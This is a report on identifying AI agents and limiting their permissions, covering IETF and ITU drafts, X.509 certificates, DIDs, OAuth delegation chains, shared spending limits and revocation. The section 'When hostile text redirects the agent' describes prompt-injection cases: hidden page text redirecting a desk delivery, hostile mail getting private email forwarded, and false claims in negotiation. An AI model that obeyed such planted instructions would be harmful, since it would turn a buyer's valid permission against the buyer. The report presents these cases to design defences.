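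The charter's narrow scope settles an argument from the group's July meeting in Vienna. According to the minutes from IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla called discovery at internet scale implausible and Jonathan Rosenberg called it unsolvable. Others wanted a broader scope, and Usama Sardar argued that it should include trust because some of the agents people find will be malicious. The charter leaves out both trust evaluation and the management of agents' identities, so discovery will depend on identifiers that another group defines. Naveed Ihsanullah had warned about this dependence, saying that many proposals assume identities will stay constant or become available later.

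The working group will consider basing agents' names on the domain name system (DNS), which suits companies that own a domain. Steven Mih, who builds such systems, said that many agents have no domain name and asked the group not to disadvantage their operators. Participants in a 2025 ITU session had proposed a decentralised registry in which "agent cards" describe what an agent can do and where it comes from. ITU does not say who would run the registry.

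### Certificates from recognised issuers

The ITU published X.509, its certificate format, in 1988, and is now studying a tenth edition that would deal with quantum-safe cryptography, according to ITU. An ordinary certificate has no standard place for facts about an agent. Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, an individual submission to the IETF, proposes an extension that would add one. For the concierge company it would work like this:

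1. The platform running the agent sends the issuer a certificate request with the agent's public key, its name and the name of its owner.
2. The issuer checks that the platform may act for this owner and that the owner controls the domain in the agent's name, here spiffe://concierge.example/agent/tickets.
3. The issuer signs a certificate with an extra block of fields. These include the owner, the platform, a trust level from 0 to 4 and a list of permitted actions.
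4. The agent presents the certificate to the shop and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The shop follows the signatures up to an issuer it accepts, then checks that the certificate has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it.
6. The shop reads the extra fields and refuses any request outside them.

Software that doesn't recognise the extra block can skip it, so existing systems could accept the certificates immediately. But a shop with older software would accept a certificate without seeing the limits. The issuer also does not have to check that the listed actions make sense.

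The draft is also unfinished. It assigns two different numeric codes to the same extension, so two companies that picked different codes could not read each other's fields. Its sample certificate lists purchasing among the actions of a procurement agent at trust level 2. The draft allows purchasing only from level 3, so a shop that followed the rules would have to refuse the agent's purchases.

### Decentralised identifiers

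A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its holder can create without a certificate issuer, such as did:example:7f3a. It leads to a short file, the DID document, which contains the holder's public keys. Depending on the type of DID, this file sits on a shared ledger or at a web address, or software can work it out from the identifier itself. The DID says nothing about who the holder is, so the designs for agents pair it with verifiable credentials:

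1. The concierge's software creates a key pair and a DID, and publishes the DID document.
2. An issuer, perhaps a payment company or a business register, checks who controls the DID and signs a credential stating that the concierge company operates this agent.
3. The agent sends the shop its DID and the credential. The shop replies with a random number, which the agent signs.
4. The shop fetches the DID document and uses the public key in it to check that signature.
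5. The shop checks the issuer's signature on the credential and whether the issuer has withdrawn it, then decides whether it trusts this issuer.

After step 4, the shop knows only that it is dealing with whoever controls the DID. Step 5 again relies on a recognised issuer, so this design decentralises the names but still depends on issuers for most of the trust. The concierge benefits because it doesn't depend on one issuer for its name, and with most types of DID it can replace a lost key and keep the name.

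| | X.509 certificates | DIDs with verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust anchor | Issuers on the relying party's list | The system that stores DID documents, plus the credential issuers the relying party accepts |
| Revocation | The issuer publishes a list or answers live queries | The holder changes the DID document, or the issuer withdraws the credential |
| Offline use | Works, except for fresh revocation data | Works on the same terms if the relying party has stored the DID document and the issuer's key |
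| Privacy | Each relying party sees the same name and owner, and public logs may list the certificate | The holder can use a separate DID for each relying party and reveal only some claims |
| Cost | Low if the issuer only checks a domain automatically, higher if staff check a company | DIDs are cheap, but the checks behind a credential still cost money and relying parties need new software |

Revocation is difficult in both designs. Sharif wants the issuer to update a certificate's status within 60 seconds and the shop to check that status at every interaction, which adds work to every request. Fayad lists revocation at scale among the things verifiable credentials still lack. Sharif's draft also does not say who would choose the trust anchors for agents, meaning the issuers whose certificates are accepted. For websites, browser makers decide which issuers their browsers accept.

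A company that owns a domain and already manages certificates would probably find X.509 easier. A private person whose agent deals with dozens of shops has more to gain from DIDs, mainly in privacy. The designs can also be combined. A 2025 talk hosted by ITU suggested extending the same infrastructure with a free automatic issuer for agents, certificate authorities built on a blockchain, and DIDs with credentials. ITU's programme for its X.509 Day in May 2026 included a session on connecting X.509 with decentralised identity.

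### Five ITU drafts

Five of Study Group 17's drafts relate to these choices. The most basic is X.dpidm-aAI, which the study group offered to the IETF in June. It would standardise the vocabulary and give design guidelines for managing agents' identities. ITU's *Terminology and design guidelines for Agentic AI identity management* (2025) names Thales, NEC, Soonchunhyang University and Korea's internet security agency as the draft's backers and gives December 2027 as the target date. The editors had a revised text, ITU's *1st Revised baseline text for X.dpidm-aAI* (2026), ready for the June plenary.

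X.aiidm would define which fields an agent's identity record contains and how to link them to whoever controls the agent, to its model and to the policies that apply. This could fill the gap in the model layer, where vendors now use their own version names. ITU's *Canonical agentic AI identity data model* (2026) lists only Canada as a backer. The target date is June 2027, six months before the vocabulary is due, so the two drafts could easily define the same words differently.

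The third draft, X.AIA-dii-req, assumes that agents will have DIDs on different ledgers and sets security requirements for making those DIDs work together, including consistent revocation and recovery. State Grid, China Unicom and ZTE support it. The draft is due in December 2028, according to ITU's *Security requirements for DLT-based decentralized identity interoperability across artificial intelligence agents*.

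The other two are technical reports. XSTR.id-AA-dis would describe an architecture and workflows for managing agents with DIDs and credentials. Korea submitted the first text in August (ITU's *1st baseline text for XSTR.id-AA-dis* (2026)). XSTR.athena would analyse what "telco-grade" identity for agents requires and propose a framework that covers an agent's whole life cycle.

Two of the five drafts focus on decentralised identifiers, and none is mainly about X.509, the ITU's own certificate format. The summaries that ITU-T Study Group 17 has published contain no rule for deciding whether an agent that has changed is still the same agent.

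### What deployed agents do now

Until such standards exist, each vendor decides how its agents identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven publish a stable User-Agent string and a range of network addresses that websites can check it against. Six use Chrome-like strings and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like ordinary visitors. One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests so websites can verify them with a published key.

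For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. They relied on what vendors document and did not test the agents, so some may behave better or worse than documented. The figures are also almost a year old. But vendors have a reason to stay vague, because websites often block automated visitors. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent browses "like a human".

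Websites may be able to recognise agents anyway. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a site with five small tasks and recorded how six agents opened connections, formatted and timed their requests, and moved the mouse. Claude and Gemini looked almost identical at the network level but differed in their mouse and keyboard behaviour. Using all the data, a simple classifier told the six agents apart from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. It was much less reliable early in a visit, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of just over 60% after three requests.

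These results come from one website that the researchers controlled. A vendor could hide its agent by changing the behaviour that identifies it. The method also recognises only the software, so a shop would learn that a visitor is using Browser Use but not who is running it.

### When is it still the same agent?

A shop might want to recognise a returning agent in order to enforce a limit, block a faulty program, find the responsible company or predict what the agent will do. Recognition is only useful if the agent is the same in the respect that matters for that purpose. The following four cases show how an agent can be the same for one purpose but not for another.

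If the vendor replaces the model at midnight, the agent's name, address and key stay the same, so it still passes every check at the shop. This is the right result for assigning responsibility, since the concierge company still runs the agent and the customer has not withdrawn permission. But the unchanged identity is misleading for predicting behaviour, because earlier tests were of a different model. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with one part for the system and another for the particular instance, and say the system part should change with the model.

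That solution depends on somebody keeping the information current. Chan and colleagues noted that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. In Sharif's extension, the "agentVersion" field holds the version of the extension's format. The model has a separate attribute, but the draft does not require it, so an agent could change models several times before a one-year certificate expires. Users can cause the same problem by switching models, and nine of the 30 agents in the index let them choose between models from different vendors.

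When popular tickets go on sale, the concierge might run a thousand copies of its agent. If hidden text on a web page hijacks one copy, the shop will want to block it and keep serving the other 999. To do that, the shop needs an identifier for each copy, not just a workload identity that they all share. But if the shop allows two tickets per customer, it has to apply that limit to each principal, here the fan, rather than to each agent. A thousand copies should get two tickets in total if they all work for one fan, and 2,000 if each works for a different fan.

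Chan and colleagues suggest that an instance should keep its identifier when a user saves and reloads it, because its history still affects what it does. If a user splits one conversation into two branches, they suggest giving each branch a new identifier with a link to the original.

An agent may start several sub-agents to compare prices and shut them down seconds later. These sub-agents should count as part of the agent that started them for responsibility and spending limits, but they should be identified separately for investigations, with links back to their parent, so that investigators can find out which one went wrong. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts sub-agents with several AI companies to make scam calls. The police could follow the links from any one call to the person behind them all.

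Ordinary certificates are poorly suited to short-lived helpers. Under Sharif's draft, an agent cannot sign certificates for its helpers, so each helper needs its own from an issuer. The shortest suggested lifetime is an hour, so a helper that runs for ten seconds would leave a certificate that stays valid for nearly an hour after it stops. It seems better to identify only the helpers that contact outsiders. Even then, a user can break the link between two instances by pasting text from one into a new one. A company could detect this only by comparing its customers' inputs, and Chan and colleagues would reserve such comparisons for high-stakes uses.

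One operator can pose as many. A ticket tout, for example, can create 500 decentralized identifiers (DIDs) in a few minutes, or spread certificates across several subsidiaries. For purchase limits, bans and customer ratings, all these identities should count as one operator. For other purposes, separate identities can be acceptable, since an honest company may not want its suppliers to pool their records of what it buys.

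The identifiers alone will not reveal the tout. Fingerprinting of the kind Kang and colleagues tested might show that 500 customers use the same software, but 500 honest customers could also be using the same popular agent. The shop needs an issuer that checks who the operators are and gives each of them only one credential for a given purpose. Even then, people could use their own credentials to buy tickets for the tout. Chan and colleagues compare this to buying alcohol for minors and think it would be difficult to track or prevent.

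### Should every agent be identifiable?

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing machine identities, would give every AI agent a unique, persistent identifier and a designated human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. The case for a universal rule like this goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents can cause harm at many services at once, for example by flooding discussion forums with spam.
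2. To stop an agent or get compensation, people have to find out which agent it is and who is responsible for it.
3. Existing labels do not allow this. An API token usually works at one service, and a network address may not point to one agent.
4. If identifiers are voluntary, the operators who do the most harm will leave them out.
5. Therefore every agent should have one.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is mostly right, although *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that OAuth tokens can already help trace an incident. Chan and colleagues concede that the police in their scam-call example could go through internet providers instead, so identifiers might only save time.

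The fourth step is the weak one, because operators who would leave out a voluntary identifier would also try to evade a compulsory one. They could run their agents themselves or use an AI company that doesn't issue identifiers. A universal rule would work only if services turned away agents without identifiers, but Amazon's trouble with Comet shows that a service cannot always tell an agent from a customer. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments rather than a universal rule. In these experiments, agents without an identifier could still use a service, perhaps at a slower rate.

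Privacy is the main objection. If an agent shows every shop the same identifier, the shops can combine their records, much as advertisers do with cookies. Records from an assistant used for years would give a detailed picture of its user's life. Chan and colleagues also worry that thieves could steal the database linking identifiers to users, or that governments could force companies to hand it over. Advertisers and political campaigns could aim messages at one person's agent. If a criminal copies an identifier, its rightful owner may be accused and lack the expertise to rebut the accusations.

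A universal rule would also end some anonymous use. People can look up debt advice online without giving the website their name, and it is hard to see why sending an agent to do it should be different. The work of Kang and colleagues weakens this objection a little, since websites can apparently detect the agent whether or not it carries an identifier. But detecting that a visitor uses ChatGPT does not identify which user is looking for debt advice.

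Small developers and people who run their own agents could also lose out. Sharif's certificates require the agent's owner to be an organisation with its own domain, which a student running an agent on a laptop is unlikely to have. Chan and colleagues warn that such users could be locked out of services or forced to go through an AI company. This could happen even without a law, if agents with identifiers start dealing mainly with each other.

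Automation could plausibly answer the last objection. The non-profit Let's Encrypt automated the issuing of website certificates, and Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents. An automatic check would let a shop recognise a returning agent, which may be enough for small purchases, though it would not prove who runs the agent.

The usual answer to the privacy concern is a pseudonymous credential. The agent shows each shop a different identifier, while an issuer knows who is behind them and reveals it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. This would stop shops from combining their records, but a government could still learn who is behind the agent by pressuring the issuer. Supporters should also admit that these pseudonyms, like the existing labels criticized in the third step of the argument, do not follow an agent from one service to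 the next. If the agent spams ten forums, each forum sees a different name. The issuer could connect the complaints, but only if the forums report them and somebody at the issuer reads them.

The other reply is to require identification only for acts with serious consequences. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring it for large payments and for contacting people, for instance by phone. This seems the most sensible rule for now. It lets agents read a web page without identifying themselves. It also fits the advice from participants in the ITU's 2025 session, who wanted to weigh the burden of verifying an agent against the risk of impersonation.

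It is hard to decide when to ask an agent for identification. If a shop asks for it on purchases above $1,000, an agent will soon make 50 purchases of $100 instead. To enforce its limit, the shop has to add up the agent's purchases, so it must recognise the agent from the first one. A pseudonym that stays the same within one shop is enough for that, provided the operator cannot easily get a second one. If the agent spreads its purchases over 50 shops, no single shop can see the total, and only a party that can link the pseudonyms could enforce the limit.

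## Giving an agent limited permission to act

A shop that recognises an agent from its first purchase can add up what the agent spends, but it needs a separate record of permission to know how much the customer agreed to spend. Public offices need one too. If an agent applies to renew a bakery's trade licence, the licensing office has to know that somebody entitled to act for the bakery asked for the renewal.

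### Representation, mandate and delegation

The World Bank divides this problem into three legal concepts, which its digital specialist Marie Eichholtzer explained in a webinar on 11 November 2026, according to Biometric Update. Representation is the basis for acting for another person or organisation, such as being a child's parent or a company's director. A mandate is a defined grant of authority, for example to renew one licence and pay the fee. Delegation means passing that authority to someone else, if the grant permits it.

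Each of these can fail even if the other two don't. If the bakery's director resigned last month, a mandate they sign today is invalid, however carefully they word it. A current director can sign a valid mandate for the licence, but the agent may then use it to apply for a loan. Or the agent may stick to the licence but hand the job to another agent, even though the director had forbidden it.

Eichholtzer also listed what every grant should record. For the bakery, the record might look like this:

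| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The bakery |
| Grantor | Its director |
| Actor | The filing agent, under its own identifier |
| Permitted acts and their limits | Renew the trade licence and pay the fee, up to €200 |
| Individual or joint action | Individual: the agent may file without a second representative |
| Validity and status | 1 to 31 March, active |
| Further delegation | Not allowed |

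When a concert fan sends an agent to buy tickets, the fan is both the principal and the grantor, so shopping software can easily merge the two fields. A licensing office has to keep them separate, because the principal is the bakery, which gets the licence, and the grantor is the director, whose signature the office has to check. The list has a place for a limit but no obvious place for how much of it the agent has already used, which matters once several agents share a budget.

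### What public services can check today

Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems can answer the questions a service has to ask before it lets an agent act:

| Question | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who approved this action? | Strong, through national ID systems |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak, and the proof often rests on administrative records alone |
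| Does this particular action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

These are broad judgements about many countries, and some countries do better. Still, the pattern makes sense, because governments built ID systems to establish who a person is, and each later question depends on facts that an ID card doesn't contain. The answer to the last question also changes with every request, so no register can hold it in advance.

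A service can check a grant in three ways. One is to keep its own record. The director registers the agent on the licensing office's website, so each check is a quick look-up and a withdrawal takes effect immediately. But the director also has to register the agent with the tax office and every other service the agent uses, and remember to remove it from each one when it is no longer wanted.

Another way is to check with an authoritative outside source. In Finland, online services can query the Suomi.fi e-Authorizations system in real time to find out whether someone may act for another person or organisation. The director then changes one record, and every service gets the update. But all the services depend on that source being available, and whoever runs it can see which services the bakery deals with.

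The service can also accept portable, digitally signed evidence such as a verifiable credential, which Eichholtzer compared to a sealed letter of authority. The EU is testing this approach under its digital identity framework. A service can check the credential offline, and an office abroad needs only the issuer's public key to check it, which makes this look like the best choice across borders. However, the credential can't show whether the director has withdrawn permission since it was signed. Portable evidence therefore suits a one-off request with modest consequences, but a service that lets an agent spend money repeatedly should also run a live check that the permission is still valid.

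### Why lending a password fails

Sharing a password with an agent is the easiest way to give it permission to act, but it gives the agent access to the whole account. Participants in a 2025 ITU session wanted to replace this practice with authorization that is limited in scope and can be revoked, and the World Bank says agents should never use a citizen's login.

A shared password also hides the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, because the service cannot distinguish the agent from the customer it acts for. If the agent orders 40 desks, the shop's records show that the customer ordered them. The shop cannot set a lower limit for agents than for people, and it cannot block the agent without locking out the customer. The standard contrasts this with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own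 identity and the token names both parties.

A token that names only the agent would be just as bad. Suppose a concierge company's agent serves a thousand customers and the shop knows it only as "concierge". The shop then has to let it use any of the thousand accounts, and one customer could trick it into ordering on another's card. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing its authority this way. If the token also names the customer, the shop can refuse an order on any other account.

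### From consent to a checked order

*Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization**, describe how to build this from existing OAuth standards. Suppose a buyer is furnishing a home office and wants an assistant agent to order from suppliers on an online marketplace. The assistant then engages a procurement agent to find a desk. The process would go roughly like this:

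1. The assistant works out what access it needs and sends the buyer's browser to the marketplace's authorization server with a request to order furniture for up to €500.
2. The buyer signs in there, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, reads the request and approves it. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser.
3. The assistant presents the code and authenticates with its own credentials. It receives an access token with the buyer as subject, the assistant as client, the marketplace as audience, a scope and an expiry time.
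4. To bring in the procurement agent, the assistant sends the server this token along with one that identifies the procurement agent. It asks for a new token that covers a single desk order of up to €300.
5. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. It issues a token that has the buyer as subject and the procurement agent as current actor, and lists the assistant as an earlier actor.
6. The procurement agent sends its order with the new token. The supplier's service checks the token's signature, expiry, audience and scope, and whether these two parties may place this order. If the token is just a random string, the service asks the authorization server what it stands for.

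The buyer enters their password only on the authorization server's sign-in page. The language model doesn't receive the password or the tokens, because the draft bars models from accessing credentials.

Step 4 is the token exchange that Jones and colleagues define. Their standard lets a client request a narrower token but doesn't require the server to issue a narrower one, because it leaves the trust model to each deployment. An authorization server with a careless policy could turn a €500 permission into a €5,000 one and still follow the protocol.

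Under the standard, services must also ignore earlier actors, whose names are included only for information, when they decide on access. A supplier that has had trouble with the assistant can't refuse the order for that reason if the procurement agent presents a valid token. The authorization server has to act on any problem with the assistant at step 5, before it issues the new token. A separate "may_act" field helps by letting a token name who is allowed to take over as actor.

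Services may look for the agent's name in different places. Kasselman and colleagues put it in the client field of an access token, while the exchange standard uses an actor field. In an individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that no consistent profile exists for showing delegation across the main types of OAuth token, and proposes one.

### Five hundred euros and two procurement agents

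In June, Fayad used a similar chain of a user, an assistant agent, a procurement agent and a supplier's agent to show what current standards lack. According to Fayad, OAuth covers delegated authorization but not chains with several links, and verifiable credentials don't yet handle delegation that changes while agents work.

The supplier's agent normally works for the supplier, under the supplier's own mandate, which might allow discounts of up to 10%. The buyer's authority therefore stops at the procurement agent or any helper it engages, although Fayad's slide labels the whole line a delegation chain. The sale has to fall within both the buyer's mandate and the supplier's.

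On the buyer's side, each grant can be treated as the set of actions it allows. An action is permitted only if every grant from the buyer down allows it, so the authority at the end of a chain of three grants is their intersection:

*A* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ *G*₃

Suppose the procurement agent engages an ordering agent as well, and the grants are these:

| Grant | Goods | Spending limit | Suppliers | Until |
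|---|---|---|---|---|
| *G*₁: buyer to assistant | Office furniture | €500 for the day | Any in the EU | Midnight |
| *G*₂: assistant to procurement agent | Desks and office chairs | €300 | Any | 6 pm |
| *G*₃: procurement agent to ordering agent | Desks and kitchen tables | €800 | Three approved firms | 8 pm |
| Intersection | Desks | €300 | Those of the three in the EU | 6 pm |

The procurement agent wrote "€800" and "kitchen tables" into its grant, but neither has any effect because the agent couldn't pass on authority it didn't have. Each link added to the chain can only narrow the set of permitted actions or leave it unchanged. This is a useful property for a standard to require because a mistake far down the chain can't enlarge what the buyer allowed, provided somebody checks every link.

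Suppose the assistant engages two procurement agents, one for a desk and one for a chair, and allows each to spend €300. Each sub-grant is within the €500 the buyer allowed, so both pass the intersection test. If the desk costs €290 and the chair €280, both orders also pass, but together they cost the buyer €570. The agents could have spent up to €600.

The test fails because it checks each action separately, while the buyer set a limit on the total. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts the two agents spend, the intersection ensures that each is at most 300, but the buyer also wanted *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 500.

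The assistant could split the budget in advance and give each agent €250. Nobody then has to track their combined spending, but one agent may run short while the other has money left. A €290 desk and a €150 chair cost €440 together, well within the buyer's limit, yet the agent buying the desk would have to turn it down because it costs more than €250.

The alternative is a shared count of the money left. Before ordering, each agent asks whoever keeps the count to reserve the money it needs. The agent buying the desk reserves €290, which leaves €210, so the other agent's request for €280 fails and that agent has to find a cheaper chair or go back to the assistant. If the desk is sold out, the €290 returns to the pool. Whoever keeps the count has to check the balance and deduct the money in a single step. Otherwise both agents could see €500 left at the same moment and both go ahead.

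The marketplace could run this counter for purchases on its own site, but a supplier couldn't, because it sees only its own sales. If the agents shop more widely, the buyer's card issuer is probably the best candidate, as long as every purchase goes on that card. If the agents use two payment systems, only the buyer's side can see all the purchases. The assistant's operator could then keep the count, preferably in ordinary code rather than in the model's memory, but suppliers would have to trust that operator.

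Portable credentials alone also can't enforce a total spending limit. If two suppliers each check the same signed €500 limit offline, both will find it valid, so the agent could spend €500 with each.

### Actions after the permission ends

Suppose the buyer changes their mind and withdraws permission. A service that checks a token's signature and expiry, but never asks whether the token is still good, will go on accepting it until it expires. With a 15-minute token and an agent that takes four actions a minute, the number of further actions could reach

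15 × 4 = 60

if the buyer withdraws permission just after the server issued the token. If withdrawals come at random moments, the average is about half that. At €5 an action, 60 actions would cost €300.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the damage. A one-minute token allows at most four further actions after revocation, but the agent has to renew it 60 times an hour instead of four. If the service checked with the authorization server before every action, the delay would fall to almost nothing, but this one agent would generate 240 queries an hour. The service would also need a rule for when the server is down. Refusing every action would mean that a fault at the authorization server stops every agent, while accepting every action would stop revocation from working.

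Kasselman and colleagues favour short-lived credentials and describe a way to notify services of a withdrawal. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, services can subscribe to notices that a session has ended or that someone may have stolen a token. A service that gets a notice must stop using its stored tokens and decisions. This needs far fewer messages than constant checking, but it protects only the services that subscribe.

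Chains make the delay longer. As Jones and colleagues explain, token exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one, and it leaves passing on a revocation to each implementation. Suppose the buyer withdraws permission at minute 0, and at minute 14 the assistant exchanges its token at a second company's server that hasn't received the revocation. If the new token lasts 15 minutes, the procurement agent can keep acting until minute 29. The assistant could take 56 actions in the first 14 minutes and the procurement agent 60 in the next 15, for a total of 116. The server could avoid this by never letting a new token outlast the old one. The token exchange standard allows such a rule but doesn't require it, and a standard for agents probably should require it.

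A shared spending count solves part of this problem without an additional check. Since agents have to reserve money before each purchase, the counter can reject new reservations as soon as the buyer withdraws permission. Messages, deletions and changes to records usually have no such counter, so a service needs another live check for those. It seems reasonable to let an agent read stock levels on a 15-minute token but to check again before it pays or deletes anything. Revoking permission does not undo an order that has already gone through.

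### When hostile text redirects the agent

So far, the agent has at least tried to do what its principal wanted. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the agent will read, which can make the agent use a valid permission against the person who gave it.

The attack works because the text of a supplier's web page reaches the model through the same channel as the buyer's instructions, and the model can't reliably identify which text it should follow. The agent's code sends the model the buyer's request along with other context, and the model picks a tool. The code calls the tool, adds the result, such as the text of the web page, to the context and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the job is done.

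Suppose a product page contains a note, in white text on a white background, that the buyer has moved and the desk should go to a different address. The procurement agent then orders a €290 desk to that address. The supplier's service has no reason to refuse the order, because the token is genuine, the buyer and agent are the right ones, the supplier is on the list and the price is within the limit. These checks cover which actions the agent may take, so they don't catch an attacker who influences which permitted action it chooses.

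Keeping credentials away from the model doesn't prevent this, though it does stop hostile text from getting the model to reveal them. The code around the model will still attach a valid token to any order the model generates. Transaction tokens, which are short-lived and tied to the details of one transaction, have the same limitation. A thief who finds one in a log file can't use it to raise the amount. But if the agent was already following an attacker's instructions when it placed the order, the token will protect the wrong address from being changed.

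About 100 people attended a side meeting on agent security at the IETF in March 2026. According to the minutes, threats to agents are more implicit than usual because they arrive in content, and the gaps include a lack of fine-grained access control. Finer control limits the harm. If the buyer's grant fixes the delivery address, the hidden note can at worst cause the agent to send the buyer an unwanted desk, which they can return. If the grant also limits purchases to three named suppliers, a fake shop can't take the money.

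These limits also stop some legitimate jobs. An agent that can deliver only to the buyer's home can't send a present to the buyer's sister. One that can use only three suppliers can't fill the order if all three have sold out. The buyer may then widen the grant to get things done, which leaves no protection if the grant ends up covering everything.

Some permissions that are safe separately are dangerous together. The assistant might need to read the buyer's email to find order confirmations, and it needs to send messages to suppliers. If it has both permissions, a hostile message could cause it to forward the buyer's private email to a stranger. Neither the email service nor the messaging service would detect the problem, because each handles only one of the two steps.

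Negotiation between agents is hard to filter because the supplier's agent is supposed to influence the procurement agent. Saying "these desks usually sell out by noon" is ordinary sales talk, but saying "your buyer has approved the larger model" is an attack. A filter that looks for commands will catch some of these attacks, but a well-written lie can look just like a product description. It is therefore safer to check the proposed order against the buyer's grant than to judge every message.

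That check has to run outside the model, since a model that has accepted a false instruction would approve its own order. Eichholtzer's principle is that the AI never polices itself. In its list of risks for agents, the security organisation OWASP similarly recommends short-lived permissions for a single task, a separate identity for each agent and an authorization check on every privileged action. Monitoring the agent's behaviour and asking a person to confirm risky orders can catch some of what these measures miss.

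### Writing the limits as rules

To check an order automatically, a service needs the limits in a form that software can evaluate. They can be written in a policy language such as Rego or Cedar. A rule might let the procurement agent place an order for this buyer if the price is at most €300, the day's total stays at or below €500 and the goods go to the buyer's home. A separate program, the policy engine, checks each request against the rule and approves or rejects it. Given the same inputs, it produces the same result every time, however persuasive the text on a web page may be.

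The engine can only use the facts it receives. To apply the daily limit, it needs the day's total from whoever keeps the count. It also needs a definition of "day", because a limit that resets at midnight lets an agent spend €500 at 11:59 pm and another €500 two minutes later. Somebody has to decide whether a standing lamp counts as office furniture. If the supplier chooses the category, it has an incentive to choose one that allows the sale.

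The harder step comes earlier, when somebody has to turn a request like "get me set up to work from home" into limits on goods, prices and suppliers. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to do this as a planning step before it asks for authorization, but they leave the method out of their draft. If the model writes the limits, it should do so before it reads any outside pages, because hostile text on those pages could influence the limits meant to contain it. The buyer still has to read the limits and notice if they are too broad.

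The rules are also hard to move between companies. Each service defines its own OAuth scopes, so "order" may include returns at one marketplace but not at another. Kasselman and colleagues don't want their specification to standardise a policy format because they think policies depend too much on local risks and regulation. They ask only that each policy be versioned, open to review and consistently applied. Lombardo, a co-author, mentions AuthZEN, a standard way for services to query a policy engine, as one option for handling what the specification leaves open.

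This choice is defensible inside a company, which can define its own terms. It works less well for the buyer, whose grant of permission has to mean the same thing to suppliers who have never worked together. A small shared vocabulary for amounts, currencies, recipients, times and further delegation would cover most of the furniture example without requiring agreement on a full policy language.

### Permission to pay

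Payments are a good place to start with a shared vocabulary, because card companies already agree on what "amount" and "merchant" mean. Of the parties that check an AP2 purchase, the firm that supplies the card credential is best placed to track the agent's total spending, provided all of the agent's purchases go through it.

A company that sends an agent to buy supplies also needs to prove that the person who signed the agent's limits may speak for the company, an area the World Bank rates as weak. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of identification codes for companies, proposes an Agent Mandate Credential for this. The agent would present verifiable proof of identity, of the authority delegated to it and of the relationships between the organisations involved. The proposal builds on the verifiable LEI, a digitally signed version of the company code, and also calls for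 services to enforce machine-readable policies while agents run. GLEIF would like its own codes to be the basis of such a scheme, but suppliers do need this proof, because a supplier that gets an order from a company's agent can't do much with an unknown employee's signature.

For individuals, the World Bank has proposed a conceptual model of a reusable payment credential. It would carry the results of the identity checks that banks already have to make, so a customer could join a new payment provider without repeating them. Biometric Update's *World Bank proposes conceptual model for VC-based reusable digital payment IDs* reports that the credential would also let automated agents act for users under clearly defined rules.

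### Drafts on calling tools and other agents

Two of Study Group 17's drafts cover agents calling on something else to act. The more general one, X.S-AIAI, is a security framework for agents that invoke other agents, tools or reusable software modules. ITU's *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent* lists the threats the framework should address, including intercepted messages, poisoned workflows, misused tools and false identities when agents move between organisations. It also says that existing standards fail to deal with permissions that change during a task.

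That describes what goes wrong in the furniture example fairly well. The draft is supposed to define a standard workflow for invocation. That workflow would be a natural place to require that every sub-grant stay within the limits of the grant it came from and that somebody keep the count, but the published summary doesn't include that much detail. China Mobile, the research academy CAICT and the payments company Ant Group support the work, which should finish in early 2028.

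X.sr-AIapi would set requirements for services that offer AI functions through a programming interface. ITU-T Study Group 17 considers it directly relevant to how agents use outside tools. The planned controls include "capability authorization and combination control", which could address pairs of permissions such as reading email and sending messages. But a service can apply this control only to its own functions. If different companies provide the email and messaging services, the agent's operator or the authorization server would have to detect the combination.

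The IETF's WIMSE working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a working group version replaced it in September 2026. Lombardo lists several newer proposals that address gaps in it. One adds the agent's identity and operating limits to transaction tokens, and another lets a token from one organisation serve as the basis for a new one elsewhere. A third would send notices when an agent's credentials change or are no longer trusted, which could shorten the delay after a withdrawal.

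These proposals matter most for agents that work across several companies. At an ITU workshop, a speaker from the OpenID Foundation said that existing frameworks can already support agents that stay within one organisation or help users access their own data. A company whose assistant, procurement agents and budget system all use one authorization server can already track their total spending and cut off every agent. The buyer with a €500 limit and suppliers in three countries cannot yet rely on being able to do either.

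## Deciding whether an identified agent can be trusted

An agent can stay within every limit in its grant and still do the job badly. A procurement agent with €300 for a desk might order one that is too wide for the room, return it and order the same model again. The supplier can confirm that the buyer authorised each order, but it would also want to know how often the agent returns what it orders. In *Identity is not enough*, slides for an ITU workshop in June, Gorlla (2026) describes such an agent as verified, authorised "and still wrong". Gorlla divides trust into identity, authorisation and behaviour, and notes that there is no shared standard for behaviour.

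### What the ITU means by trustworthiness

The ITU defined trust well before it started work on agents. *Trust in ICT* (2017) includes a Recommendation that describes trust as a measurable belief or confidence, based on past behaviour and expectations about the future. In this sense, trust is the supplier's belief or confidence in the agent. ITU treats trustworthiness as a property of the agent and divides it into ability, integrity and benevolence. The procurement agent shows ability if it reliably picks suitable desks, integrity if it reports prices and addresses accurately, and benevolence if it cooperates with the supplier, for example by not reserving desks it will never buy.

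The Recommendation describes benevolence as a desire to do good to others. A supplier cannot observe what an agent desires, if it desires anything. The Recommendation also lists more measurable attributes under benevolence, such as availability and credibility, but an agent could have both and still work against the supplier.

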